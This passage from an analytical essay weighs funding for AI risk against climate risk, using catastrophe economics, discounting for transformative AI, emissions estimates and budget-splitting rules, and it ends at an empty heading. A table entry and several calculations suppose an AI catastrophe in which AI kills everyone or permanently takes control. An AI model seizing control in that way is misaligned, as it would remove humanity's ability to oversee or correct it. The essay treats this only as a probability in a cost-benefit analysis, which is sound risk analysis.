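The calculations so far mostly value work on one risk as if the other did not exist. This can mislead governments, because preventing one catastrophe changes how much it is worth paying to prevent another. It can also mislead donors, because transformative AI might arrive before most of today's climate work produces its benefits.

### Paying to prevent two catastrophes

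A government can be wrong to prevent two catastrophes even if preventing either one would be worth the cost. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two catastrophes and two dates, now and later. Each catastrophe will halve consumption at the later date unless the government averts it, so together they would reduce consumption to a quarter of its current level. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption at both dates. There is no discounting, and η, as in the Ramsey rule, is 2. The wellbeing from consumption C is then −1/C, so a total closer to zero is better.

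| Catastrophes averted | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Averting both is better than averting neither, but averting exactly one is best.

This happens because each catastrophe makes the other more worth averting. While both threaten, people would give up as much as 40% of consumption to avert one, because they expect the other to leave them poor, and losses hurt poor people more. Once the government has averted one, that extra reason disappears, and averting the other is worth only 33% of the remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs. To avert both, people would give up at most 60% of consumption, not the 80% found by adding two separate estimates of 40%.

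Martin and Pindyck summarise their general result as "benefits add, costs multiply". Let w be the largest share of consumption worth giving up to avert a catastrophe while all the others still threaten, and let τ be the share it actually costs. In terms of wellbeing, the benefit and the cost are:

B = (1 − w)^(1 − η) − 1

K = (1 − τ)^(1 − η) − 1

The government should choose the set of catastrophes that maximises:

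(1 + B₁ + B₂ + …) / ((1 + K₁) × (1 + K₂) × …)

If it is certain to avert the first catastrophe, the second is worth averting only if:

B₂/K₂ > 1 + B₁

In the example, B is 0.67 and K is 0.54 for each catastrophe, so the ratio of B to K is 1.24. That is enough for the first catastrophe, which needs a ratio above 1, but not for the second, which needs 1.67. If η is 1, the second also needs only a ratio above 1.

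Martin and Pindyck show that dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then moving down the list can also fail. In another example, averting the largest catastrophe is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting each of two smaller ones is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. A government that could avert only one should choose the largest, but if it can avert several, it does best by averting only the two smaller ones.

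### Seven catastrophes in one budget

Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven catastrophes, using what they call "very rough" estimates. They converted deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. The last two columns give the share of consumption worth paying to avert each catastrophe, and whether the government should avert it.

| Catastrophe | Chance per year | Average loss | Cost of averting it | If η is 2 | If η is 4 |
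|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 2% | 17% | 2% | 15.9%, avert | 30.9%, avert |
| Climate | 0.4% | 20% | 4% | 4.8%, leave | 18.0%, avert |
| Nuclear terrorism | 4% | 5.5% | 3% | 8.6%, avert | 14.1%, avert |
| Bioterrorism | 4% | 3% | 3% | 4.7%, avert | 7.9%, leave |
| Floods | 17% | 1% | 2% | 6.1%, avert | 9.6%, avert |
| Storms | 14% | 1% | 2% | 5.1%, avert | 8.2%, leave |
| Earthquakes | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.1%, leave | 2.0%, leave |

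At an η of 2, averting a climate catastrophe is worth slightly more than it costs, but it doesn't meet the higher threshold that the other five create. At an η of 4, it does, because a climate catastrophe is the most damaging of the seven, though also the rarest, and a high η gives much more weight to deep losses.

The conclusion against averting a climate catastrophe at an η of 2 is fragile. It would reverse if averting the catastrophe cost about 3.3% of consumption instead of 4%, and the 4% comes from doubling an estimate of what it would cost countries to comply with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The model also assumes that the chance of a climate catastrophe is the same every year, though Martin and Pindyck concede that it probably rises over time. A rising chance would shift some of the danger from the early decades, which count most at their 2% rate of pure time preference,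 to later ones.

AI is not on their list of seven catastrophes, but their formulas can include it if it threatens a large but recoverable loss of consumption. A government that removed the AI threat completely should treat the seven exactly as in the table, because the higher hurdle would cancel the extra value that the AI threat had given to averting them. If the government left the AI threat in place, averting a climate catastrophe would be worth more, because AI might already have made people poorer when it struck.

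A threat of extinction has the opposite effect. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left for climate change to harm, so later climate benefits are worth less while that risk remains. Martin and Pindyck's main model can't represent this, because it assumes that a catastrophe makes people poorer and the economy then continues to grow.

These results matter for governments that might spend several percent of national income on a risk, as Jones's model recommends for AI. But a foundation that gives away $100 million a year spends about a millionth of the world's income. Its grants don't noticeably change people's wealth or how many dangers they face, so it can compare projects by ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

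Governments can also reduce a risk without removing it. If each further cut costs the same share of remaining consumption, Martin and Pindyck find that a government should usually avert each catastrophe completely or not at all, with at most one exception. But if the first cuts are very cheap and the last ones extremely expensive, it should partly reduce every risk. Rising costs like these are more realistic for both AI and climate, so a national budget should probably include some money for each.

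### The chance that AI arrives first

A climate project that pays off in 2066 will do so in a world that may already have transformative AI. Let S be the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by the date of the payoff. Let k be the average value of the payoff if it has arrived, as a share of what it would have been worth otherwise. The project's later payoff should then be multiplied by:

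S + (1 − S) × k

If S is 0.3 and k is 0.5, the factor is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the payoff keeps 65% of its value.

The table uses Ord's dates for the arrival of transformative AI, and assumes a constant hazard rate after 2038.

| Year of payoff | S | Factor if k is 0 | Factor if k is 0.5 | Factor if k is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 2038 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
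| 2066 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.35 |
| 2126 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

An emissions cut produces benefits over many years, so each year's benefit needs its own factor. If half the benefit came in 2038 and half in 2126, and k were 0.5, the project would keep 65% of its value. Cooling centres that protect people from heatwaves in the next few years would keep about 90% of their value.

A k above 1 is possible, because economic growth from AI could raise emissions and make an early cut more valuable.

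If AI progress stalls, or governments stop it, S stays high and the climate payoff keeps most of its value. The factor is not very sensitive to the exact dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2065, which makes S 0.4 and the factor 0.70, close to the 0.65 from Ord's dates.

If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, k would be zero. A 10% chance of such a catastrophe after arrival would by itself reduce the expected value of a payoff in 2066 by only 7%, and a 50% chance would reduce it by only 35%. The fear that AI will end the world is therefore a weaker reason to give up on climate work than many people assume. The value of k depends mostly on what happens if AI goes well.

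A funder who includes AI catastrophe in k should leave it out of any separate survival probability.

The equivalent factor for AI work is very close to 1, because most of the benefit comes within a few decades and, on Ord's figures, an existential climate catastrophe is extremely unlikely before then.

### What AI does to emissions now

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which projected that they would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity. By November 2026 the agency had raised its 2030 projection to about 1,000 terawatt-hours and expected carbon dioxide emissions from data centres to rise by 70% by that year, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*.

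These increases are large for the places where companies build data centres, but small for the climate. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from electricity. A decade of emissions at that rate would warm the planet by less than 0.002°C. If people adopt AI faster, data centres would emit 500 million tonnes in 2035, according to the Italian energy publication RiEnergia.

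Forecasts beyond 2030 are much less certain. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, but people are also using AI for tasks such as making videos and running agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer.

AI can also reduce emissions. It can find methane leaks in satellite images, adjust the fuel mix in cement kilns and control heating so that a building uses about 10% less energy. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that widespread use of existing applications could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, four times what it expects data centres to emit. But it reports "no momentum" that would ensure this. People might also cancel out the savings, for example by switching from trains to self-driving cars.

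Energy companies told the IEA that a lack of digital skills was their biggest obstacle to using AI. Investors also gave AI-focused companies only 2% of the money that energy start-ups raised, according to RiEnergia.

The wider economic effects are of similar size. The IEA estimates that faster growth from AI could raise the world's energy demand in 2035 by 1–4%, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3% if companies adopted them widely. On net, today's AI could therefore raise or lower emissions, but by too little to move k far from 1.

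### What faster growth would do

AI would have larger effects if it changed the growth rate of the whole economy. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. In their model, growth in income per person slows to 1.8% a year by 2100 without AI, stays at about 2.1% if AI has about the same effect as earlier information technology, and rises to 4.1% if AI works like an industrial revolution.

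If climate policy stays weak, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the modest scenario and 0.8°C in the industrial revolution scenario. Data centres and other AI equipment cause much of the increase, and the rest comes from a bigger economy that uses more energy. To stop AI adding to emissions, its applications would have to cut carbon emissions per unit of economic activity by about 28% in the modest scenario and 90% in the industrial revolution scenario.

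The model also directly estimates k for emissions cuts as the social cost of carbon with AI divided by the social cost of carbon without it. This ratio shows how much AI changes the benefit of avoiding a tonne of emissions.

| Case, with weak climate policy | Damage per tonne emitted in 2050 | Damage per tonne emitted in 2100 | k in 2050 | k in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $166 | $492 | | |
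| AI like earlier information technology | $126 | $376 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| AI like an industrial revolution | $425 | $4,107 | 2.6 | 8.3 |

In the modest case, k is below 1 because AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. Ye and colleagues estimate that AI could eventually cut the damage caused by 3°C of warming from 3.1% of output to 1.8%. Without this help, k would be about 1.

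The 8.3 is measured in money, but if growth were one percentage point faster for 75 years, people would end up about 2.1 times as rich. An extra dollar would then do about half as much good if η is 1, and less than a quarter as much if η is 2. Measured in wellbeing, k would be about 4 or 2, respectively.

Other assumptions push the estimate up. In the industrial-revolution case, AI equipment alone emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2100. That is roughly what the whole world emits now, and more than a hundred times what the IEA expects from data centres in 2035. Even without AI, annual emissions in the model rise to 62 billion tonnes in 2100. But carbon dioxide emissions may already have peaked in 2025, according to the IEA's latest annual outlook, reported by Evans (2026) in the Carbon Brief article *IEA*.

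Better climate policy makes a large difference. With the best carbon tax, an AI industrial revolution raises the damage per tonne in 2100 from $356 to $557, so k is 1.6 in money. In wellbeing, k is about 0.7 if people are 2.1 times as rich and η is 1. The extra warming cancels about a quarter of the economic gains from an AI industrial revolution under weak policy, but only about 1% under the best tax. Someone who expects an AI boom therefore has a reason to support climate policy now, before the boom begins.

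### Cheap clean energy and carbon removal

Many people expect transformative AI to solve climate change by inventing better solar cells, batteries and reactors, or machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. Ye and colleagues include some emissions savings from AI, but not a breakthrough of this kind. If one happened, k could be far below 1.

Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today will do $200 of damage, nearly all of it after 2060. If AI makes it possible to remove a tonne for $50 from 2060 onwards, avoiding the emission today saves later generations only the $50 removal cost and the small amount of damage done before then. This makes k about 0.25.

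Lowering the global temperature by 0.1°C would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which would cost $11 trillion at $50 a tonne. A society that AI had made very rich might gladly pay this, but it would also need time to build and power the machines.

The current AI boom suggests how slowly this could go. AI companies have more money than almost any industry in history, yet the IEA finds that slow grid connections and shortages of gas turbines and memory chips are holding back their data centres. Faster invention would not remove these delays at once, though capable robots might eventually.

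Carbon removal also can't reverse all climate damage. If an ice sheet has passed its point of no return, cooling the planet later will not save it. Work that prevents irreversible changes before AI arrives therefore has a higher k than work that avoids damage people could later repair. The difference would be smaller if AI could slow the ice directly, but nobody knows whether it could.

### A rough value for k

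The table combines these possibilities for a payoff in 2066. The 10% chance of catastrophe comes from earlier in the calculation. The other chances and all the values are guesses, meant to show how a funder could combine the possibilities.

| What happens after transformative AI arrives | Assumed chance | Assumed value of the payoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone or permanently takes control | 10% | 0 |
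| Clean energy and carbon removal quickly become cheap | 40% | 0.2 |
| Growth is modest and people adapt better | 30% | 0.8 |
| Rapid growth raises emissions | 20% | 1.2 |

The average is 0.56, which gives a factor of 0.69 when S is 0.3. Moving 20 percentage points from cheap clean energy to rapid growth in emissions raises the factor to 0.83, and moving 20 points the other way lowers it to 0.55.

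A k of 0.5 is therefore a reasonable starting point, and the order of arrival reduces the value of a typical long-term climate project by about a third. That is enough to change a close decision, but it is far smaller than the differences between good and average climate projects or between serious estimates of AI risk.

The factor also affects which climate projects to choose. When S is 0.3 and k is 0.5, nearly half of a project's remaining value comes from the 30% chance that transformative AI has not arrived. A donor should therefore favour climate work that will be useful without help from AI, such as finding the first customers for a clean technology that ordinary companies could then improve. Speeding up research that AI would soon do anyway is less valuable.

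### How climate stress could make AI more dangerous

Climate change could also raise AI risk. Countries may need to agree on limits for AI development and check that nobody breaks them. Failed harvests or mass migration could occupy the officials who would do that work and make rival governments less willing to trust each other. For example, if the Atlantic overturning circulation collapsed, European governments might spend decades adapting farms, homes and power systems to a colder climate.

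There is almost no direct evidence about how strong this effect would be. The effect has to work through politics, and the arguments about war and collapse in Halstead and in Kemp et al. are little help in judging whether a climate shock would stop governments cooperating on AI in particular.

The energy crisis of 2026 is a loose comparison. It began with the war on Iran, not the weather, and disrupted oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Evans reports that many countries responded by using more electricity in place of imported fuel, which helps the climate. But November's UN climate talks failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035. Countries might have failed to agree anyway, so it is hard to say whether the crisis helped or hurt cooperation.

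A rough calculation shows why the effect could still matter. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a severe climate shock comes shortly before transformative AI, that such a shock makes a good international agreement 10 percentage points less likely, and that an agreement would cut the risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 5%. The possibility of a shock then adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.05 percentage points to the risk of AI catastrophe, which is half of Ord's estimate of existential risk from climate change this century. These inputs are guesses, and dividing each of the three factors by three would make the result 27 times smaller.

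Cutting emissions is a poor way to prevent this if AI arrives soon. At the recent pace, the world will warm by another 0.3°C by 2038, Ord's median date for AI's arrival. Halving global emissions immediately would reduce that by only about 0.1°C. Food reserves, disaster relief and better diplomacy could do more in the time available. If AI arrives in 2070 instead, emissions cuts made now would have a much larger effect on the climate governments face then.

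Some of this work could reduce both risks. When one policy averts two catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck add the benefits and count the cost once. In their two-date example, if a single programme costing 35% of consumption averted both catastrophes, total wellbeing would be −3.08, better than the −4.62 from averting one. Efforts to prevent war between the United States and China might reduce both risks, since a war could speed up a race to build dangerous AI and end cooperation on emissions.

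The two kinds of disaster could also happen together. Governments may one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would offset some of the warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it. If an AI disaster or a war then stopped the spraying for long enough, that warming would return within years, while people were still recovering from the first disaster.

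## Work a complete allocation

This section combines the estimates for each step into one calculation. The example is a foundation that can divide $1 billion between AI risk and climate risk in any proportion. A few real funders make decisions on this scale. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, across all its causes.

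### The rule for dividing the money

If returns are logarithmic, the good done by the next dollar spent on a risk is:

w / (R + x)

The weight w is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the size of the loss, the discount for its date and the tractability of the problem. R is what everyone else will spend on the same kind of work before the action deadline, and x is what the foundation spends.

The foundation should start with whichever risk has the higher value of w/(R + x). That value falls as x grows. Once it has fallen to the level of the other risk, the foundation should fund both and keep the two values equal:

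w₁ / (R₁ + x₁) = w₂ / (R₂ + x₂)

If another dollar does more good on one risk than on the other, the foundation should move money to that risk until the two values are equal. If the money runs out first, that risk gets the foundation's whole budget. The values are equal when total spending on the two risks, from all funders including the foundation, is in the same ratio as the weights, so the foundation can calculate the split directly.

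The research group Rethink Priorities runs a fund that works much like this. The group's *Methodology* describes a model that allocates a budget $2 million at a time. Each instalment goes to the charitable funds that look best at that point, and their scores are then lowered to reflect diminishing returns. The launch version assumed a $200 million budget. The model covers AI safety, nuclear weapons, pandemics, global health and animal welfare, but not yet climate change.

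The rule fails if returns rise before they fall. For example, a research programme may achieve almost nothing until it can afford a laboratory. Bobtcheff, Gollier and Zeckhauser (2007), in *Resource Allocation When Projects Have Ranges of Increasing Returns*, point out that this pattern is common when the output is a probability, such as the chance that a research project succeeds. A funder with a small budget should then put all of it into one project, because splitting it could leave each project unable to afford a laboratory. Cotton-Barratt also warns in *Areas of endeavour* that the logarithmic formula is least reliable for very new fields and nearly finished ones.

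### An invented baseline

This baseline uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. Other people will spend $1 billion on AI risk and $10 billion on climate risk before the deadlines. The weight w is 1 for AI and 7 for climate.

Total spending, including the foundation's $1 billion, will be $12 billion. The weights add up to 8, so AI should end up with one eighth of the total, or $1.5 billion. Others are already providing $1 billion of that. The foundation therefore gives $500 million to AI and $500 million to climate, and the two values are equal:

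1 / (1 + 0.5) = 7 / (10 + 0.5) = 0.67

Climate is the more important problem here, but it doesn't get the whole budget because other people have already funded its best opportunities. Before the foundation spends anything, the next dollar is worth 1/1 = 1 for AI and 7/10 = 0.7 for climate. The first $429 million therefore goes to AI, which lowers the value of another AI dollar to 0.7. After that, climate gets seven dollars for every dollar to AI, so the remaining $571 million splits into $500 million for climate and $71 million for AI.

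The split also depends on the size of the budget. A donor with $100 million should give it all to AI, because the money runs out before the value of further AI spending drops to 0.7. A donor with $10 billion should give AI only 16%, because the split of a budget that large has to follow the weights more closely.

A small change in the inputs can shift the allocation away from an even split. The table shows how far each input can change, with the others held fixed, before the whole $1 billion goes to one risk.

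| Input | Baseline | Everything goes to AI | Everything goes to climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate's weight, if AI's is 1 | 7 | 5 or less | 11 or more |
| What others spend on AI | $1 billion | $0.43 billion or less | $1.57 billion or more |
| What others spend on climate | $10 billion | $14 billion or more | $6 billion or less |

When the decision is close, a wrong split does only slightly less good than the best one. In the baseline, putting all the effort into AI risk does 7% less good than splitting it evenly, and putting it all into climate risk does 11% less.

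How quickly returns diminish can matter more than any of these inputs. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Coefficient Giving tends to assume logarithmic returns by default, but in 2021 it modelled the charity evaluator GiveWell with returns that diminish more slowly, making the value of the next dollar inversely proportional to spending to the power of 0.375. Using that power for both risks in the baseline would send the whole budget to climate, because the money others have already spent there would have used up fewer of the good opportunities than under logarithmic returns.

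Some climate projects have almost no diminishing returns, because each tonne of emissions they avoid costs about the same. If the value of a climate dollar stayed at 0.7 no matter how much the foundation spent, AI would get the first $429 million and climate the remaining $571 million.

### Three outlooks

The next step is to replace the invented weights with ones built from the earlier estimates. Others' spending stays at $1 billion and $10 billion for now, so any change in the split comes from the weights.

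The **existential outlook** counts only existential risk and doesn't discount it. Ord's dates and a 10% chance of catastrophe after arrival give a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe within the next hundred years. Ord's figure for climate is 0.1%, or about 0.07% after the one-third reduction for the chance that transformative AI arrives first.

The **welfare outlook** counts harm to people alive when it happens, up to 2100, and discounts it at Nordhaus's market rate of 5%. The calculation expresses losses as shares of world output, so if output grows by 2% a year, the discount rate for those shares is 3%.

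Jones values an American life at $10 million, or about 118 years of GDP per person. If the same multiple holds everywhere, killing everyone would cost 118 years of world output. Ord's dates imply an 8.4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, or 5.5% after discounting, so the expected loss is 6.4 years of output. This assumes the worst case, in which the catastrophe kills everyone.

For climate, suppose annual damage rises in a straight line from zero now to 10% of output in 2100. That is slightly above Takakura's highest estimate and less than half of Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's. The discounted damage adds up to one year of output, or 0.7 years after the reduction for AI's arrival.

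The **sceptical outlook** keeps the same discounting and climate damage but reflects distrust of speculative forecasts. It uses the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the years, and leaves out the possibility that AI will transform climate work. It also treats AI work as half as tractable as climate work because nobody can measure what AI safety grants achieve, though the factor of a half is a guess.

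| | Existential | Welfare | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from AI | 9% of humanity's future | 6.4 years of output | 0.18 years of output |
| Expected loss from climate | 0.07% of humanity's future | 0.7 years of output | 1.0 year of output |
| Tractability of AI work, if climate's is 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Climate's weight, if AI's is 1 | 0.008 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Split | All to AI | All to AI | $10 million to AI, $990 million to climate |

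The results for the existential and welfare outlooks are hard to overturn. Climate's weight would have to be about 650 times as large under the existential outlook, and 48 times as large under the welfare outlook, before climate received anything. Climate would also receive something under the welfare outlook if AI risk by 2100 were below about 0.18%, or if climate work were 48 times as tractable as AI work. The market discount rate hardly matters. Without any discounting of shares of output, climate's weight in the welfare outlook would roughly double, but AI would still get everything.

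The sceptical outlook gives a much less stable answer. Raising the AI risk from 0.38% to 0.59% produces an even split, and at 0.83% everything goes to AI. Treating AI work as equally tractable gives AI about $860 million. The climate damage estimate is just as important. AI gets about $160 million with Takakura's 8.6% in 2100, and everything with the 3.1% that Ye and colleagues estimate for 3°C of warming. A sceptic therefore has good reason to give climate some of the money, but not to be confident about how much.

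### Using actual spending

The figures of $1 billion and $10 billion are also unrealistically low. With $2 billion a year going to AI safety, as assumed earlier, R for AI is effectively about $20 billion on Ord's dates. R for climate philanthropy is $375 billion over 25 years. These sums are so large that another $1 billion hardly changes the value of the next dollar, so the foundation should nearly always give everything to one risk. It should split the money only if climate's weight is between about 17 and 18 times AI's.

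Real foundations also choose between particular kinds of work, and some kinds are small enough for $1 billion to make a difference. The hypothetical neglected climate niche in an earlier example will receive $0.75 billion over 25 years and could remove a tenth of the climate problem. The table shows the value of the first dollar spent on AI risk compared with a dollar of average climate philanthropy and a dollar in that niche.

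| Outlook | AI dollar, if an average climate dollar is worth 1 | AI dollar, if a niche climate dollar is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Existential | 2,400 | 48 |
| Welfare | 170 | 3.5 |
| Sceptical | 1.7 | 0.03 |

Even the sceptic should slightly prefer AI to average climate philanthropy, but should value the niche 30 times as much as AI. Under the welfare outlook, AI's lead over the niche would disappear if work by companies and governments brought the total effort on AI safety to four times charitable spending. For anyone who doesn't hold the existential outlook, the quality of the best available climate project can therefore matter more than the discount rate.

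### Averaging the outlooks

Suppose the foundation's board gives 40% of its confidence to the existential outlook, 30% to the welfare outlook and 30% to the sceptical one. For each project, it could multiply the value under each outlook by its confidence in that outlook and add up the results, then choose the project with the highest total.

This is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, recommends estimating the relative values of projects in different fields and then equalising marginal values across fields and years. Fixed shares for each field would only roughly approximate that calculation.

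The drawback of averaging is that an outlook with high stakes can determine the allocation even when the board finds another far more plausible. Suppose the board considered only the welfare and sceptical outlooks, using the baseline spending figures. If it had more than 2% confidence in the welfare outlook, averaging would put the whole $1 billion into AI. The threshold is so low because expected losses are about seven years of output under the welfare outlook and about one under the sceptical outlook.

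Averaging can produce all-or-nothing results even when the stakes are equal. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor called Jane who has 60% confidence in a moral theory that makes deworming pills five times as good as soup kitchens, and 40% confidence in one that makes soup kitchens five times as good. If Jane gives d% of her money to deworming, the average value is:

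0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises with d, so all the money should go to deworming. The sum also assumes that a unit of value means the same thing in both theories, which many philosophers doubt. The board would have the same difficulty comparing the whole future of humanity with years of output.

### Dividing the budget among the outlooks

The board could instead divide the money among the outlooks in proportion to its confidence in each. The shares for the existential and welfare outlooks, $700 million in total, would go to AI, and the sceptical outlook's $300 million would go to climate.

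Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* defends a looser version of this. The organisation divides its money among four worldviews, which emphasise global health and wellbeing, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. It argues that no neutral scale can settle which is right, that the best opportunities under each run out, and that working in several fields makes it easier to change direction later. It has no precise formula for the shares, and it thinks smaller donors can reasonably concentrate on one area.

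It also states the main objection, that a funder with better information might find that one worldview points to far better opportunities than the others, and dividing the money would then waste much of it. A philanthropist can't go bankrupt the way an investor can, and so has less need to spread risk. These objections are strongest when the disagreement is about facts.

A strict division can also produce a result that is poor by every theory's standards. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' examples, Jane has equal confidence in a theory that more births are better and a theory that fewer are better. Half the money would pay for fertility treatment and half for contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Spending everything on malaria nets would be better according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore imagine a representative for each theory who owns a share of the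 money and can make deals with the others.

A deal of this kind could help the foundation. For example, one representative might have $700 million and care only about AI risk, while another has $300 million and cares only about climate. Both think that diplomacy between the United States and China would be 80% as valuable per dollar as their own projects. If they put their combined $1 billion into diplomacy, each gets the equivalent of $800 million spent on their own projects, which is more than either could achieve alone.

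Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible deals using the mathematician John Nash's rule, which multiplies the two sides' gains over acting alone and picks the deal with the largest product. Here, putting everything into diplomacy produces gains of 100 and 500, for a product of 50,000. Moving $62.5 million back to AI changes the gains to 112.5 and 450, for a product of 50,625, which is the largest possible. This deal depends on the two sides agreeing about how useful diplomacy would be.

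### Minimising the largest regret

Regret is the difference between what a decision achieves and what the best decision would have achieved. Under the **minimax regret** rule, the foundation calculates the regret of each split under each outlook and chooses the split whose largest regret is smallest. The table uses the baseline spending figures and shows regret as a percentage of the best possible result under each outlook.

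| Method | Split | Existential regret | Welfare regret | Sceptical regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | All to AI | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Dividing the budget | $700 million to AI, $300 million to climate | 23% | 23% | 18% |
| Minimax regret | $740 million to AI, $260 million to climate | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The main attraction of minimax regret is that the board doesn't have to agree on how likely each outlook is. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, add that it gives public bodies a clear procedure that looks fair to the companies affected. Minimax regret also avoids a fault of judging each option only by its worst result, which can mean giving up large gains in other scenarios for a tiny improvement in one that is terrible whatever anyone does.

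DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad (2022), in *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting*, used minimax regret to choose a climate policy without settling the dispute over discount rates. They combined six climate models with seven rates from 1% to 7%, worked out the best policy for each of the 42 combinations, and added a policy of doing nothing. The best policy by minimax regret was based on a low rate of 2%, and that policy kept warming below 2°C under most of the cost and damage assumptions.

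Britain's electricity system operator uses a version called Least-Worst Regret to decide how much generating capacity the country should buy. The rule weighs the cost of power cuts against the cost of unneeded power stations. For 2027/28 the operator recommended 5.0 gigawatts, 0.4 gigawatts more than the rule gave, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026). The expert panel accepted this ad hoc "risk premium" but asked for a more formal method. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025, *CSNP*), at the University of Edinburgh, had already begun comparing possible replacements for the rule.

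One weakness is that the answer can depend on an option the foundation doesn't choose. Suppose an AI programme has a value of 10 under the existential outlook and 4 under the sceptical one, while a climate programme has values of 3 and 10. The largest regret is 6 for AI and 7 for climate, so the foundation chooses AI. Now someone proposes a third programme with values of 0 and 12. AI's largest regret rises to 8, climate's stays at 7 and the new programme's is 10, so the foundation switches to climate. Anderson and Zachary warn that applicants could exploit this by submitting proposals they expect the foundation to reject.

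The rule also requires the foundation to choose scenarios instead of probabilities, so a board member could change the result by adding an extreme outlook that nobody finds plausible. The result also depends on the units. If the foundation measured regret in years of output instead of percentages when comparing the welfare and sceptical outlooks, it would give AI about $990 million, because much more is at stake under the welfare outlook.

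In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), Ord calls it a mistake to choose a plan to minimise regret. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made years of their work useless, but that feeling doesn't show that the plan was a bad bet.

The best method depends on the disagreement. The sceptical and welfare outlooks differ mostly on facts, such as the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the board should average their estimates. The existential and welfare outlooks differ on how much future people matter, so dividing the budget or bargaining is easier to defend. Minimax regret is most useful for checking that the chosen split isn't disastrous under any outlook the board takes seriously.

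Rethink Priorities runs six methods and takes a weighted average of the splits they recommend. This avoids choosing a single method, but it still has to judge how much weight to give each one. Its *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* found that small changes to the list of projects, or a small amount of risk aversion, can radically change the recommended split. When the fund launched, one critic worried that the researchers' backgrounds could bias hundreds of such judgements. Rethink Priorities replied that publishing its assumptions lets anyone challenge them.

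### The researcher's version

A researcher has working years to allocate instead of dollars, and usually can't divide them. Consider a climate researcher with 25 years of work left who is thinking of moving to AI safety. Moving is better if:

M × skill × (useful years in AI) > (useful years in climate)

M is the value of a year of AI work relative to a year of climate work, when the people doing them are equally good at their own work. Skill is how productive the researcher would be in AI safety as a fraction of their productivity in climate research. The useful years in AI exclude time spent retraining and any years after transformative AI arrives.

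If retraining takes two years, the researcher can expect about 12.8 useful years in AI safety on Ord's dates. The 25 years in climate research count as about 17.3 after the reduction for AI's arrival, so moving is worthwhile only if M × skill is more than 1.35. A researcher who would be 60% as productive in the new field should move only if M is above about 2.2. If retraining took six years, as a doctorate and a first job might, the useful years would fall to 9.5 and the same researcher would need an M above 3.

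In the invented baseline, M is 1/0.7 = 1.43, so a researcher should move only if they would be at least 94% as productive in AI safety. Few people would be that productive after changing fields. The foundation's first $429 million should still go to AI, because money doesn't become less effective when it moves between fields.

With actual spending figures, M is about 33 under the existential outlook for a researcher in the neglected climate niche, who should move to AI risk even if they would be much less productive there. Under the welfare outlook, M is about 2.4, so a researcher who would be 60% as productive after moving has almost nothing to gain. Under the sceptical outlook, the researcher should stay.

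These figures slightly overstate the value of retraining, because extra work does the most good if AI arrives early, when someone still in training can't help. A short project in the new field would test the skill estimate before the researcher gives up a career. A newcomer also needs supervision, and experienced staff are already scarce in AI safety.

Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord says doctorates and major career changes take years to pay off but can then be extremely valuable. In the 2026 interview, he guessed that the chance of AI arriving first could cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. A project with ten times the impact of the quick alternative would easily make up for that loss. He wants the field to cover both early and late arrival, while each person specialises in what they do best.

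### Common errors

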